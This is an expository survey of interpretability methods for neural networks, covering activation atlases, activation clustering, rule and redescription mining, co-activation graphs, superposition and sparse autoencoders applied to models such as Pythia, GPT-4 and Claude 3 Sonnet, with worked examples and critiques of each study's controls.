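A flat map distorts distances. Four points can all be the same distance from one another in three dimensions, but not on a page, and in 512 dimensions up to 513 points can be. UMAP preserves some local neighbourhoods at the expense of other distances, so a wide gap on the map need not mean a large difference in activations. Carter and colleagues could trace a path across the map from a single person to a crowd, but they caution that they don't know what such a path looks like in the original space. The layout also changes with UMAP's settings, and t-SNE,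 a similar method, can give a different one.

Averaging adds another distortion. If half the rows in a cell have activations of 2 and 0 for two neurons, and the other half have 0 and 2, the average is 1 and 1, which none of the inputs produced. The picture for that cell would show a blend that the network may never have encountered. Carter and colleagues also tried clustering the rows without a map, but found the resulting pictures less interpretable. They were judging readability, so their finding doesn't establish which method finds more genuine groups.

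### Clustering whole layers

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) clustered the activations in the full space, without the map. Each row of their tables represents a whole image. An image network applies each neuron at many places in the image, so they usually averaged each neuron's activations over the image. They then divided each neuron's column by its largest absolute value, so that no neuron would dominate the distances merely because of its scale. Unlike conversion to z-scores, this keeps zero at zero, so an absent feature still counts as absent.

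Their clustering program, HDBSCAN, groups densely packed rows and leaves isolated rows out of every cluster. Users don't have to specify the number of clusters in advance. Hierarchical clustering, by contrast, places every item in a tree, even if the data contains no groups.

Bäuerle and colleagues found a cluster of images of people holding fish in a late layer of ResNet50 V2, an image network trained on ImageNet. When they checked the training pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, almost all showed somebody holding the fish. The network may therefore have learned to recognise the angler as well as the fish. Other researchers had already reported this bias, but Bäuerle and colleagues found it by clustering, without first having to think of "person holding a fish" as a concept. Finding out whether the network depends on the person would require testing it on pictures of tench without people.

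The clusters depend heavily on how the analyst prepares the table. In an early layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, averaging each neuron's activations split pictures with an artificial white background into three clusters. Adding the standard deviation put most of these pictures in one cluster. Using only each neuron's highest activation mixed them with pictures that merely contained bright areas. The number of clusters also generally grew with the number of pictures, so it doesn't show how many concepts a layer has learned.

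Bäuerle and colleagues asked eight machine learning practitioners to name some of the clusters, and the practitioners mostly agreed on the names. For a series of clusters in successive layers that led to the class "sulphur butterfly", the names most participants gave went from "animals that can fly" or "winged animals" to "butterflies" and then "yellow butterfly". Agreement between people shows that a cluster is easy to describe, but Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that the description may still differ from what the network responds to.

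### Why ordinary rule mining returns millions of rules

A cluster of inputs doesn't show which neurons work together to produce it. *Association rules*, a standard data-mining tool, describe which items occur together. A rule X → Y means that rows containing all the items in X usually contain those in Y too. Its *support* is the number of rows that contain both X and Y, and its *confidence* is that number divided by the number of rows that contain X. In the on/off table for the four-pixel pictures, the rule "neuron 1 → neuron 2" has a support of one row and a confidence of 100 per cent. High confidence alone doesn't make a rule informative. In this case, neuron 2 is on for every picture, so any other neuron would predict it just as well.

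An ordinary rule miner returns every rule above a chosen support and confidence. Fischer and Vreeken (2019), in *Sets of Robust Rules, and How to Find Them*, note that this typically yields millions of rules. Many are redundant. Suppose ten neurons in one layer and ten in the next always switch on together. Any group of one or more neurons from the first ten then predicts any such group from the second ten with perfect confidence. Ten neurons form 1,023 such groups, so this single regularity produces 1,023 × 1,023 rules, more than a million. Raising the thresholds doesn't help, because they all have the same support and confidence.

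### Choosing rules by the bits they save

ExplaiNN, the program that Fischer and colleagues present in *What's in the Box?*, judges a whole set of rules at once. It cuts activations to on or off at zero, puts the columns of two layers side by side and looks for the rules that compress the resulting table most. This applies the principle of *minimum description length*, which prefers the model with the smallest total of

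(bits needed to state the rules) + (bits needed to state the table, given the rules).

Suppose a sender has to tell a receiver which of 100 inputs switch on neuron Y, and the receiver knows only that there are 40 of them. The number of possible sets is C(100, 40), the number of ways to choose 40 items from 100, so identifying the right one takes

log₂ C(100, 40) ≈ 93.5 bits.

Now suppose the receiver already has the column for neuron X, which is also on for 40 inputs, and that both neurons are on for 38 of these. Using the rule X → Y, the sender states for which 38 of X's 40 inputs the rule holds, and then which two of the 100 inputs make up the rest of Y's activations:

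log₂ C(40, 38) + log₂ C(100, 2) ≈ 9.6 + 12.3 = 21.9 bits.

The rule saves about 71.6 bits, but the sender also has to state the rule. If the two layers together had 1,000 equally active neurons, naming X and Y would take about 10 bits each, and the other details would bring the total to roughly 26 bits. Including the rule would still shorten the message by about 46 bits.

If X and Y were unrelated, they would overlap on about 16 inputs. Sending Y through the rule would then take about 112 bits, more than sending it alone, so ExplaiNN would reject the rule. Even an overlap of 25 would save less than half a bit, which is less than it takes to state the rule. The method therefore rejects many chance patterns without a separate significance test. It also avoids most redundant rules, because once one rule accounts for Y's activations, a second rule about the same activations saves almost nothing.

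A genuine association shortens the description of the data by an amount roughly proportional to the number of inputs, while the length of the rule itself hardly changes. A larger sample can therefore justify more rules about the same network, much as Bäuerle and colleagues found more clusters with a larger sample.

### A greedy search that tolerates noise

ExplaiNN can't compare all possible sets of rules, because there are far too many. It builds a set step by step instead:

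1. For each neuron y in the second layer, it lists the neurons in the first layer that predict y with a confidence above a chosen threshold, from highest to lowest.
2. It tries the first neuron on the list as X, then the first two, then the first three and so on, and keeps the version that saves the most bits.
3. It merges rules whose X sides are the same or nearly the same, so that one rule can predict several neurons, as long as the merger shortens the total description.
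4. It stops when no merger saves any more bits.

This search is *greedy*, meaning it takes the best available step each time, even if a worse step would lead to a better result later. It usually finds a good set of rules, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

Activations are noisy, so a rule that requires five neurons to be on would fail whenever one of them happened to be off. ExplaiNN therefore allows rules of the form "if at least three of these five neurons are on, then at least two of those four are on". The sender has to correct every exception, which adds bits to the message, so the program chooses the tolerance that makes the total message shortest. A rule can require anything from all the listed neurons to at least one of them. Rules about output classes need the "at least one" form because a picture has only one correct class, so a rule that required both "pug" and "Pekinese"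 would never apply.

To test whether ExplaiNN recovers real rules, Fischer and colleagues planted between 10 and 500 of them in artificial tables with 10,000 rows. Each rule had up to five items on either side and a confidence between 50 and 100 per cent. ExplaiNN found most of the planted rules exactly and returned no redundant ones. In a second test with 100 rules, it still did well when random errors in the table were almost as numerous as the entries that belonged to rules. These tests show that the search works when the data contain rules of the kind it looks for, but they can't show whether a network's activations contain such rules.

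### From dog breeds back to neurons

Fischer and colleagues applied ExplaiNN to VGG-S, another network trained on ImageNet. They first found rules from output classes to neurons in the last hidden layer, then rules from those neurons to neurons in the layer before it, and so on. The rules run in the opposite direction to the network's computation. A rule from "pug" to a neuron means that the neuron is usually on when the class is "pug", but it may also be on for many other classes.

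One rule links seven breeds of small dog, including the pug, Pekinese and Shih-Tzu, to five neurons in the last hidden layer. Feature visualisation of the five neurons together produced the kind of face these breeds share, while images for the individual neurons were hard to interpret. A method that labels neurons one at a time, such as Network Dissection, could have missed this pattern.

Other rules separated two similar breeds, the Siberian husky and the malamute. Neurons linked to both breeds produced pictures of their shared markings and head shape. Pictures from neurons linked only to huskies showed sharper heads and more pointed ears, while those from neurons linked only to malamutes showed fluffier fur. For the Great Dane, ExplaiNN found three rules whose pictures looked like three varieties of the breed, a division absent from the class labels. For another group of dogs, the rules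 involved neurons that seemed to respond to side views, with legs at the bottom and a head at the top. Side views are common in the training pictures, and Fischer and colleagues take this response as a sign of overfitting.

They also compared VGG-S with a version retrained to recognise 102 kinds of flower. Groups of neurons linked to flower classes in the retrained network produced almost the same shapes in the original, but with weaker colours. Fischer and colleagues conclude that retraining mostly changed how the network combined existing features. However, all these interpretations rest on people looking at generated pictures, and whoever described the husky's "more pointed ears" could easily have done so because they knew the breed.

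### Cutting the connections that the rules identify

Fischer and colleagues also tested the rules without relying on the pictures. For each ImageNet class, they zeroed the weights to that class's output from the last-hidden-layer neurons that a rule linked to the class. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights to the same output. For every class, accuracy fell much further when they removed the rule-linked weights, in most cases to zero.

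The result shows that the rules pick out connections that matter to the network's answers, which a correlation alone would not show.

Random weights are a weak control, though. Cutting connections from neurons that are usually on for a class will do more damage than cutting others, because a neuron that is off contributes nothing to the score. Simply ranking neurons by their average activation for each class might find connections that matter just as much. To show that the rules add something, an experiment would have to compare them with such a ranking.

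A small change in the network's scores is also enough to explain the fall to zero. With 1,000 classes to choose from, the network can get every image of a class wrong even if the correct class scores only slightly below a similar one. It often mistook barbells for dumbbells, for example, and it mistook palaces for monasteries. Because the experiment removed all the linked connections together, it doesn't show whether the five neurons for small dogs have to act as a group, or whether they respond to faces.

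### Rules for networks that classify molecules

A *graph neural network* takes graphs as inputs, such as molecules, in which the nodes are atoms and the links are bonds. Each layer updates every node's activations by combining them with those of its neighbours, so after three layers a node's activations can depend on anything up to three links away. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, mined these networks with a program called INSIDE-GNN. Its table has a row for each node of each graph and a column for each neuron, and each entry is on if the neuron's activation is above zero and off otherwise.

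A rule here states that a certain set of neurons is on together at some node when the network assigns the graph to a certain class. INSIDE-GNN prefers rules that are surprising given what it already knows. It begins with only the row and column totals of the table, from which it calculates a probability that each entry is on, assuming nothing else. For each graph that supports a rule, it then adds up −log₂ of the relevant probabilities at the most surprising node. The score for a group of graphs is

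score = (total surprise in bits) / (0.6 × number of neurons in the rule + 1).

In a small example from the paper, a rule with two neurons applies to two graphs. The expected probabilities are 0.72 and 0.34 in the first graph, and 0.99 and 0.47 in the second. The total surprise is 3.13 bits, and the score is 3.13 / 2.2 ≈ 1.4. INSIDE-GNN subtracts the score for graphs in the other class, to favour rules that distinguish the two. After accepting a rule, it sets the probabilities of the entries the rule covers to 1. Those entries are no longer surprising, so variants of the rule score poorly in the next round. ExplaiNN avoids repetition in a similar way, by not counting activations that a rule already explains.

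"Neurons 3, 6 and 7 are on" still means nothing to a chemist. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues therefore describe the nodes that support each rule by *subgroup discovery*, which searches for conditions that single out rows where some target property is unusually common. Here the target is "this node supports the rule", and the conditions concern the node's surroundings. They rate each description by its weighted relative accuracy:

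WRAcc = (share of all nodes that fit) × (share of fitting nodes that are targets − share of all nodes that are targets)

The first factor is higher for descriptions that cover more nodes, and the second is higher for those that pick out targets better than chance. If half the nodes are targets and a description fits exactly those, the score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. A description that fits every node scores zero, as does one that fits nodes at random. Unlike the coverage score in concept induction, WRAcc can't be high for a description that fits nothing.

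In a test with a known answer, each of 1,000 artificial graphs contained either a ring of five nodes or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. One rule held in 474 graphs that the network classified as houses and in 16 that it classified as rings. The best description of the rule's nodes was "two neighbours that are not linked to each other, no triangle at the node itself, and a triangle at one of its neighbours", which matches the bottom corners of the house. The WRAcc was 0.24.

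For a network that predicts whether molecules cause genetic mutations, several descriptions matched fragments that chemists already associate with toxicity, such as a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms, as in aromatic nitro compounds. By contrast, an existing method that builds artificial molecules to maximise the network's score produced 40 graphs, only one of which occurred in any real molecule in the data. Mining real inputs avoids such unrealistic examples, which were also a problem with the records that TREPAN generated.

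The rules also capture much of what the networks do. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained a decision tree using only the number of nodes supporting each rule, and it matched the network's prediction for 98 per cent of the artificial graphs and 87 per cent of the molecules in the mutation task. They also used rules to choose five links to hide in each molecule. Hiding these links changed the network's prediction for 63 per cent of molecules in the same task, compared with 31 per cent for the best of three other methods. However, they chose the rule that had the largest effect for each molecule, so part of the lead may come from having many rules to choose from.

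The descriptions are less well supported than the rules. Subgroup discovery considers only which nodes support a rule, and doesn't test how the network responds when a fragment changes. Several rules also received the same description. Those rules may be redundant, or they may differ in a way that the available conditions can't express.

### Two descriptions of the same inputs

In subgroup discovery, the rule comes first and the description follows. *Redescription mining* searches for both together. It takes two tables with the same rows but different columns, and looks for a condition on each table such that the two conditions pick out nearly the same rows. It measures the match with the Jaccard index:

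J = (rows that meet both conditions) / (rows that meet at least one)

This is the same calculation as the IoU in Network Dissection, with inputs in place of pixels. A redescription requires the match to hold in both directions, whereas an association rule from X to Y can have a confidence of 100 per cent even when Y is on for many inputs without X.

*A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models* (Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber, 2025) applied the idea to several types of network. One table can hold activations and the other the original data, or both can hold activations from different layers or networks. The conditions use ranges of activation instead of only on or off, and can combine these ranges with "and", "or" and "not".

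One of their networks diagnoses stages of dementia from test results and biological measurements. One redescription paired activations of 1.4 to 3.1 in neuron 21 and 5.25 to 13.97 in neuron 2 with a score of 4 to 10 on a clinical scale of dementia. J was 0.86 in the test data, where Mihelčić and colleagues found the pair, and 0.75 when they checked it on the separate, larger set of patients used to train the network. Of the 67 patients in the larger set who met both the activation and score conditions, 63 had Alzheimer's disease. The pattern thus holds for other patients, but it adds little medical knowledge, because the clinical scale was among the original data and is closely related to the diagnosis the network learned to predict.

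Another pair, from news stories classified by the language model BERT, linked a combination of neurons to stories containing "target" and "aspx", a file ending used for web pages. All 856 matching stories in the training data were business news, and Mihelčić and colleagues consider these words a reasonable fit for business. But both words also occur in the code of web links. The neurons may be responding to link code left in some business stories, which would reflect how the collection was compiled. A researcher could check this by removing the code and running the stories through BERT again.

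Redescriptions can also relate networks that share no neurons. In three image networks trained on handwritten digits, a single neuron in the first, a combination of five in the second and a more complicated condition in the third picked out nearly the same pictures (J = 0.97), almost all of them showing the digit 1. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had been unable to match individual neurons across their three versions of NETtalk, and this result suggests that they failed because one network can use several neurons where another uses one. Mihelčić and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the matching groups have identical function. Every accurate network has to separate 1s from other digits shortly before its output, and the networks could do this in different ways.

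As a baseline, they compared ten pairs of trained networks with ten pairs that had random weights, on each of three datasets. On all three, the method described significantly more neurons in the trained pairs. Accurate matches between networks therefore result largely from training, but this comparison doesn't show which individual matches are meaningful. Each redescription must also have a p-value of at most 0.01, but the significance test assumes that its two conditions were chosen in advance. The program instead searches a huge number of conditions and picks pairs because they overlap. A check on new data, like the one for the dementia patients, is therefore more convincing than a small p-value.

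### Networks as graphs of correlations

The simplest way to find neurons that activate together is to correlate every pair. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues did this across all layers at once in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* (2021), and used the correlations to build a *co-activation graph*. Its nodes are hidden neurons and output classes, and a link joins two nodes if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.3. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks of the activations, so it also detects nonlinear relationships.

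For MobileNetV2, an image network trained on small pictures in ten classes, the graph had 4,012 nodes and 184,144 links, or about 2 per cent of all possible links. Horta and colleagues then ran an algorithm that divides a graph into communities with many links inside them and few between them. It put deer, dogs and horses in one community, frogs, birds and cats in a second, and aeroplanes, ships, trucks and cars in a third. At a coarser setting, the two animal communities merged. Ten runs gave the same division, so the result didn't depend on the algorithm's random choices.

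The network was not told which classes were animals, but the division between animals and vehicles may come from the pictures rather than from anything it learned about animals. Vehicles and animals tend to have different shapes and backgrounds, so even simple measurements of the pictures might separate them. Similar inputs also tend to produce similar activations, as with the vowels in NETtalk. Making the same graph for an untrained network would help show how much of the division comes from the pictures.

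Horta and colleagues also tested whether the graph identifies important neurons. They ranked neurons by PageRank, which scores a neuron highly if it has strong links to other high-scoring neurons, and removed them one at a time. In three networks, accuracy fell sharply when they removed the highest-ranked neurons first, but held up much longer when they started with the lowest-ranked. A simpler ranking by the total strength of a neuron's links was unreliable, and in one network the lowest-ranked neurons mattered more than the highest-ranked.

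Correlating pairs is fast, but it can miss combinations. If neuron C is on only when exactly one of A and B is on, and A and B are independent and each on half the time, C has no correlation with either of them. A redescription could express this relationship with "and", "or" and "not". Horta and colleagues chose the 0.3 threshold by hand and acknowledge that it affects the results. The threshold also discards negative correlations, so no link is recorded when one neuron suppresses another.

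### What each method returns and what it costs

| Method | What it returns | Reported running time | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Atlas | A map of average activations, drawn as pictures | Minutes to hours | InceptionV1, one million activations per layer |
| Neural Activation Patterns | Groups of inputs | About an hour per layer | ResNet50 and Inception V3 |
| ExplaiNN | A few hundred to 3,000 rules between layers | Minutes to 6 hours | VGG-S and GoogLeNet |
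| INSIDE-GNN | Up to 60 rules, with descriptions of the nodes | 3 minutes to 59 hours | Three layers of 20 neurons |
| Redescription mining | Up to 317,284 paired descriptions, sorted by neuron | Up to 14 days on 30 processor threads | 2,048 neurons from four image networks |
| Co-activation graph | A graph of neurons and classes | None given; about 8 million correlations | MobileNetV2, 4,012 nodes |

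The running times come from different computers and tasks, so only large differences are informative. INSIDE-GNN took more than two days on a network with 60 hidden neurons per node because it searches exhaustively, skipping only combinations that cannot yield a better rule than the best found so far. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues say this demonstrates feasibility rather than practical use. ExplaiNN handles thousands of neurons in hours because it accepts a set of rules that may not be the best.

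Redescription mining is meant to describe as many neurons as possible, which brings back the problem that ExplaiNN was designed to solve. Its 317,284 descriptions cover 1,024 neurons from two language models, or about 310 per neuron. Sorting them by neuron helps readers look up a particular neuron, but not find the most important patterns in the network. Even ExplaiNN's 3,000 rules are too many to read as an explanation, although few of them repeat each other.

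An atlas or a set of clusters is an easier starting point for an analyst who doesn't know what to look for, because pictures of people holding fish can be understood directly. Rules are more useful for planning an intervention, since they specify which neurons to change. But all the methods that return rules or links use individual neurons as their basic items. If one neuron responded to both baseball stitching and sharks' mouths, ExplaiNN might join "baseball" and "great white shark" in a single rule, just as it joined seven breeds of small dog. The rule alone wouldn't show whether the classes share a meaningful property or merely activate the same neuron.

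## 2022 to 2024: splitting activations into sparse features

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. In InceptionV1, the network behind the Activation Atlas, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. From 2022, researchers tried to replace the neurons with a larger set of columns that would each respond to only one thing.

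### Three features in two columns

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A layer of n neurons can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

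The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in a layer with only two columns. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The layer stores the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of the stored numbers and the feature's direction (it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results), then replaces a negative result with zero.

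| Active, at strength 1 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the dot products for B and C are both −0.5, so the cut-off removes them and the reading is exact. When A and B are both active, each reduces the other's reading to 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel out and the layer's activations are all zero. Column 1 is polysemantic because all three features change it.

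This arrangement works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If three features are each active 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another, two or more are active together in about 5 per cent of the cases where any is active. That share rises to 57 per cent if each is active half the time.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. Their small networks had to squeeze a list of made-up feature strengths, x, into a shorter list, h, and then recover it:

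h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each direction. With five features and two hidden units, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had hidden units, because nothing removed the negative values.

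These networks only stored and recovered sparse inputs. They show that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition either. Bricken's team give a counterexample with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in one context only, the network can predict the next word with certainty there, but three words are equally likely in the other contexts, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two of the contexts, two words are equally likely in every context, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training would therefore favour a polysemantic neuron even though no directions overlap. Superposition remained a hypothesis, and researchers were challenging it again in 2026.

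### From photographs to sparse autoencoders

If superposition does occur, an analyst has to work out the three directions from only the two columns. Image researchers had already studied this problem. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trace the work to Mallat and Zhang, who in 1993 described signals as combinations of a few entries from a dictionary with more entries than the signal has numbers. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned the dictionary from data, using patches of nature photographs. Many of the entries were short edges at a particular place and angle, similar to the patterns that some cells in the visual cortex respond to. This technique, called *sparse coding*, can be applied to a network by replacing the image patch with a row of activations.

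A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does sparse coding with a second, simple network. Its encoder turns a row of activations, x, into the strengths of m dictionary entries, and its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the row:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one entry, with a length of 1, and training sets these directions along with the encoder's weights E and the constants b and c. The training loss has two parts:

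loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the *L1 penalty*, increases with the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more entries than columns can rebuild the same row in infinitely many ways. In the three-feature example, A, B and C add up to zero, so the row (1, 0) equals both A and 2A + B + C. The strengths total 1 in the first version and 4 in the second, so the penalty selects the first, which has only one active entry.

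The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate strengths. If a single entry has a true strength of 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − f)² + λf, and the best value of f is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ = 0.2. The penalty can also change which entries the dictionary contains. Describing A and B together takes a total strength of 2, but a fourth entry pointing halfway between them could describe both with a strength of 1. If A and B often occur together, training may add that entry, even though the network stores them as separate features. This might be one reason why a larger dictionary trained by Bricken and colleagues has more than a hundred entries that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

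Gao and colleagues avoided the shrinkage with *TopK*, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. The analyst chooses the number of active entries directly instead of adjusting λ to get roughly the right number. On GPT-2 small, TopK rebuilt activations more accurately than the L1 version at the same sparsity. But it uses exactly k entries for every input, however simple or complicated the input is. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each entry, so the number of active entries can vary between inputs.

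### Entries that never switch on

The analyst also chooses the size of the dictionary, and not all of its entries become useful. Some are *dead features*, which never activate. Training can't easily repair them because they have no effect on the loss and so receive no signal about how to change. Gao and colleagues report that, without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the entries in large autoencoders were dead.

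The share of dead features also depends on the network. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that, with identical settings, the share was close to zero for GPT-2 and 72 per cent for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to columns that have a large, nearly constant value for every input. If one column is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1, an entry that gives this column a weight of +0.01 starts with +10 and fires on every input, while an entry that gives it a weight of −0.01 starts with −10 and never fires.

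They measure the problem by γ, the size of the average activation row divided by the size of the typical variation around it. For an untrained autoencoder tested on 100,000 inputs, they derive that the share of entries that can never rise above zero is

Φ(−4.26 / γ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. At γ = 1, this is about one entry in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39 per cent, and under TopK many more die because they never rank among the k largest. Subtracting each column's average before training removes the constant part. For AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of entries that were dead at the start of training from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. An ordinary preprocessing step thus determined whether most of the dictionary was usable.

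### From a dictionary entry to a description

Training yields a list of numbered entries, and somebody still has to work out what each responds to. With thousands or millions of entries, researchers gave this job to language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, followed these steps:

1. Run a language model over a large collection of text and record one layer's activations for each token (a word or part of a word). They collected 5 to 50 million rows.
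2. Train the autoencoder on these rows, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor.
3. Run 50,000 fragments of other text, each 64 tokens long, through the model and the autoencoder. For each feature, find the 20 fragments with the highest activations.
4. Show five of these to GPT-4, along with the activation on each token, and ask it to describe what the feature responds to.
5. Give only the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the feature's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

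Steps 3 to 5 adapt a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier in 2023 for describing neurons. The scoring step matters because a language model will suggest a description for almost anything, much as a clustering program always draws a tree. These are the results for the first five features in one dictionary, in arbitrary order:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
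|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The second description is useless, since its predictions are slightly worse than guessing. The fourth has the highest score but lists things that seem unrelated, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a feature has a single meaning.

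A description seems more accurate than it is if the analyst sees only the strongest examples. If a neuron had activations of 8 to 10 on Korean text and 3 to 6 on academic citations, its top 20 examples would all be Korean, and "Korean text" would seem to describe it perfectly. The problem can also affect good features. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in their data but 81 per cent of those that activate the feature. The share is 98 per cent where the activation is above 5, but only 25 per cent where the feature is barely active. They therefore divided each feature's range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them.

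Strong examples also fail to show when a description is too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" scored well, although it would wrongly predict a response to "bus stop". It correctly predicts every strong example, and few random fragments contain "stop", so the test seldom exposes the mistake. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

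Scores were much lower when Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, but their sparse features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. A random sample of so few fragments may contain hardly any activations, however, so these scores are probably too low, while the mixed scores are too high.

### First results on small models

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a small open language model whose residual stream has 512 columns. Their main comparison used a dictionary with twice as many entries. They compared its average score with those of the original columns, random directions, principal components and independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations deviate most from a bell curve. The sparse features scored far higher in the early layers, but this advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal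 in the last one.

To see whether the model uses a feature, they removed one that responds to certain apostrophes. This mainly made "s" less likely as the next token, as expected for a feature that helps predict "let's" and possessives. Other features covered the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't". But the dictionary as a whole lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40.

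Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on eight billion rows and examined one with 4,096 entries most closely. One team member rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. His ratings took into account how specific an explanation was and whether it fitted both the activations and their effect on the output. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for the features' intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. These results rest on one person's judgement of 162 features and neurons.

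An automated test gave similar evidence. A language model read a description of each feature or neuron and predicted whether it makes a particular next token more likely. The predictions were right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This test is useful because the autoencoder has no access to the output of the model being studied. If a feature were only a regularity in the text, there would be no reason to expect its effect on that output to match its description.

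As a null baseline, the team shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices and trained another dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file", and others to arbitrary-looking parts of a broad context, such as computer code. The team could make little sense of the second kind, and concluded that training had created structure beyond what was in the text. But they judged the features by inspection instead of repeating the blind ratings. Researchers began comparing sparse features with random ones more strictly in 2025.

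A second model, trained on the same text from different random weights, had an Arabic feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature in the first model. Individual neurons had not matched across versions of NETtalk, so features may be more consistent across models than neurons are. But both models learned from the same data, and Arabic script stands out in it.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

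It was unclear whether the method would work on the large models that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. They kept most entries in use, partly by training those that had stopped activating to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

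| Study | Network | Dictionary entries | Dead | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 1,024 | Not given | Automated scores above all alternatives in early layers |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | 4,096 | 4% | Median human rating of 12, against 0 for neurons |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | 2%, 35% and 65% | Automated scores above those of neurons |
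| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | GPT-4 with rebuilt activations matches a model trained with 10% of the computing power |

Many of Claude's features were more abstract than those of the small models. One responded to a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other programming errors, such as division by zero. When the researchers held this feature at three times its highest normal value, the model produced an error message for code that had no error. When they held it at minus five times that value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the answer that correct code would have produced. They also held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

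These effects match the descriptions, which the researchers had based only on the inputs that activate each feature. But the settings are artificial. No input could set the error feature to a negative value, because a ReLU can't produce a negative number. A milder test switched features off where they were naturally active. The model had to complete a sentence about how John feels after he says that he wants to be alone. A feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness did the most to make "sad" more likely than "happy".

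Templeton and colleagues also checked which concepts the dictionaries lacked. Claude could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it occurred in the text. A dictionary with 12 million live entries had about an even chance of including a feature for a concept that appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. At that rate, it would take about a billion live entries to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. This is a serious limit for discovery, because unfamiliar concepts are likely to be rare.

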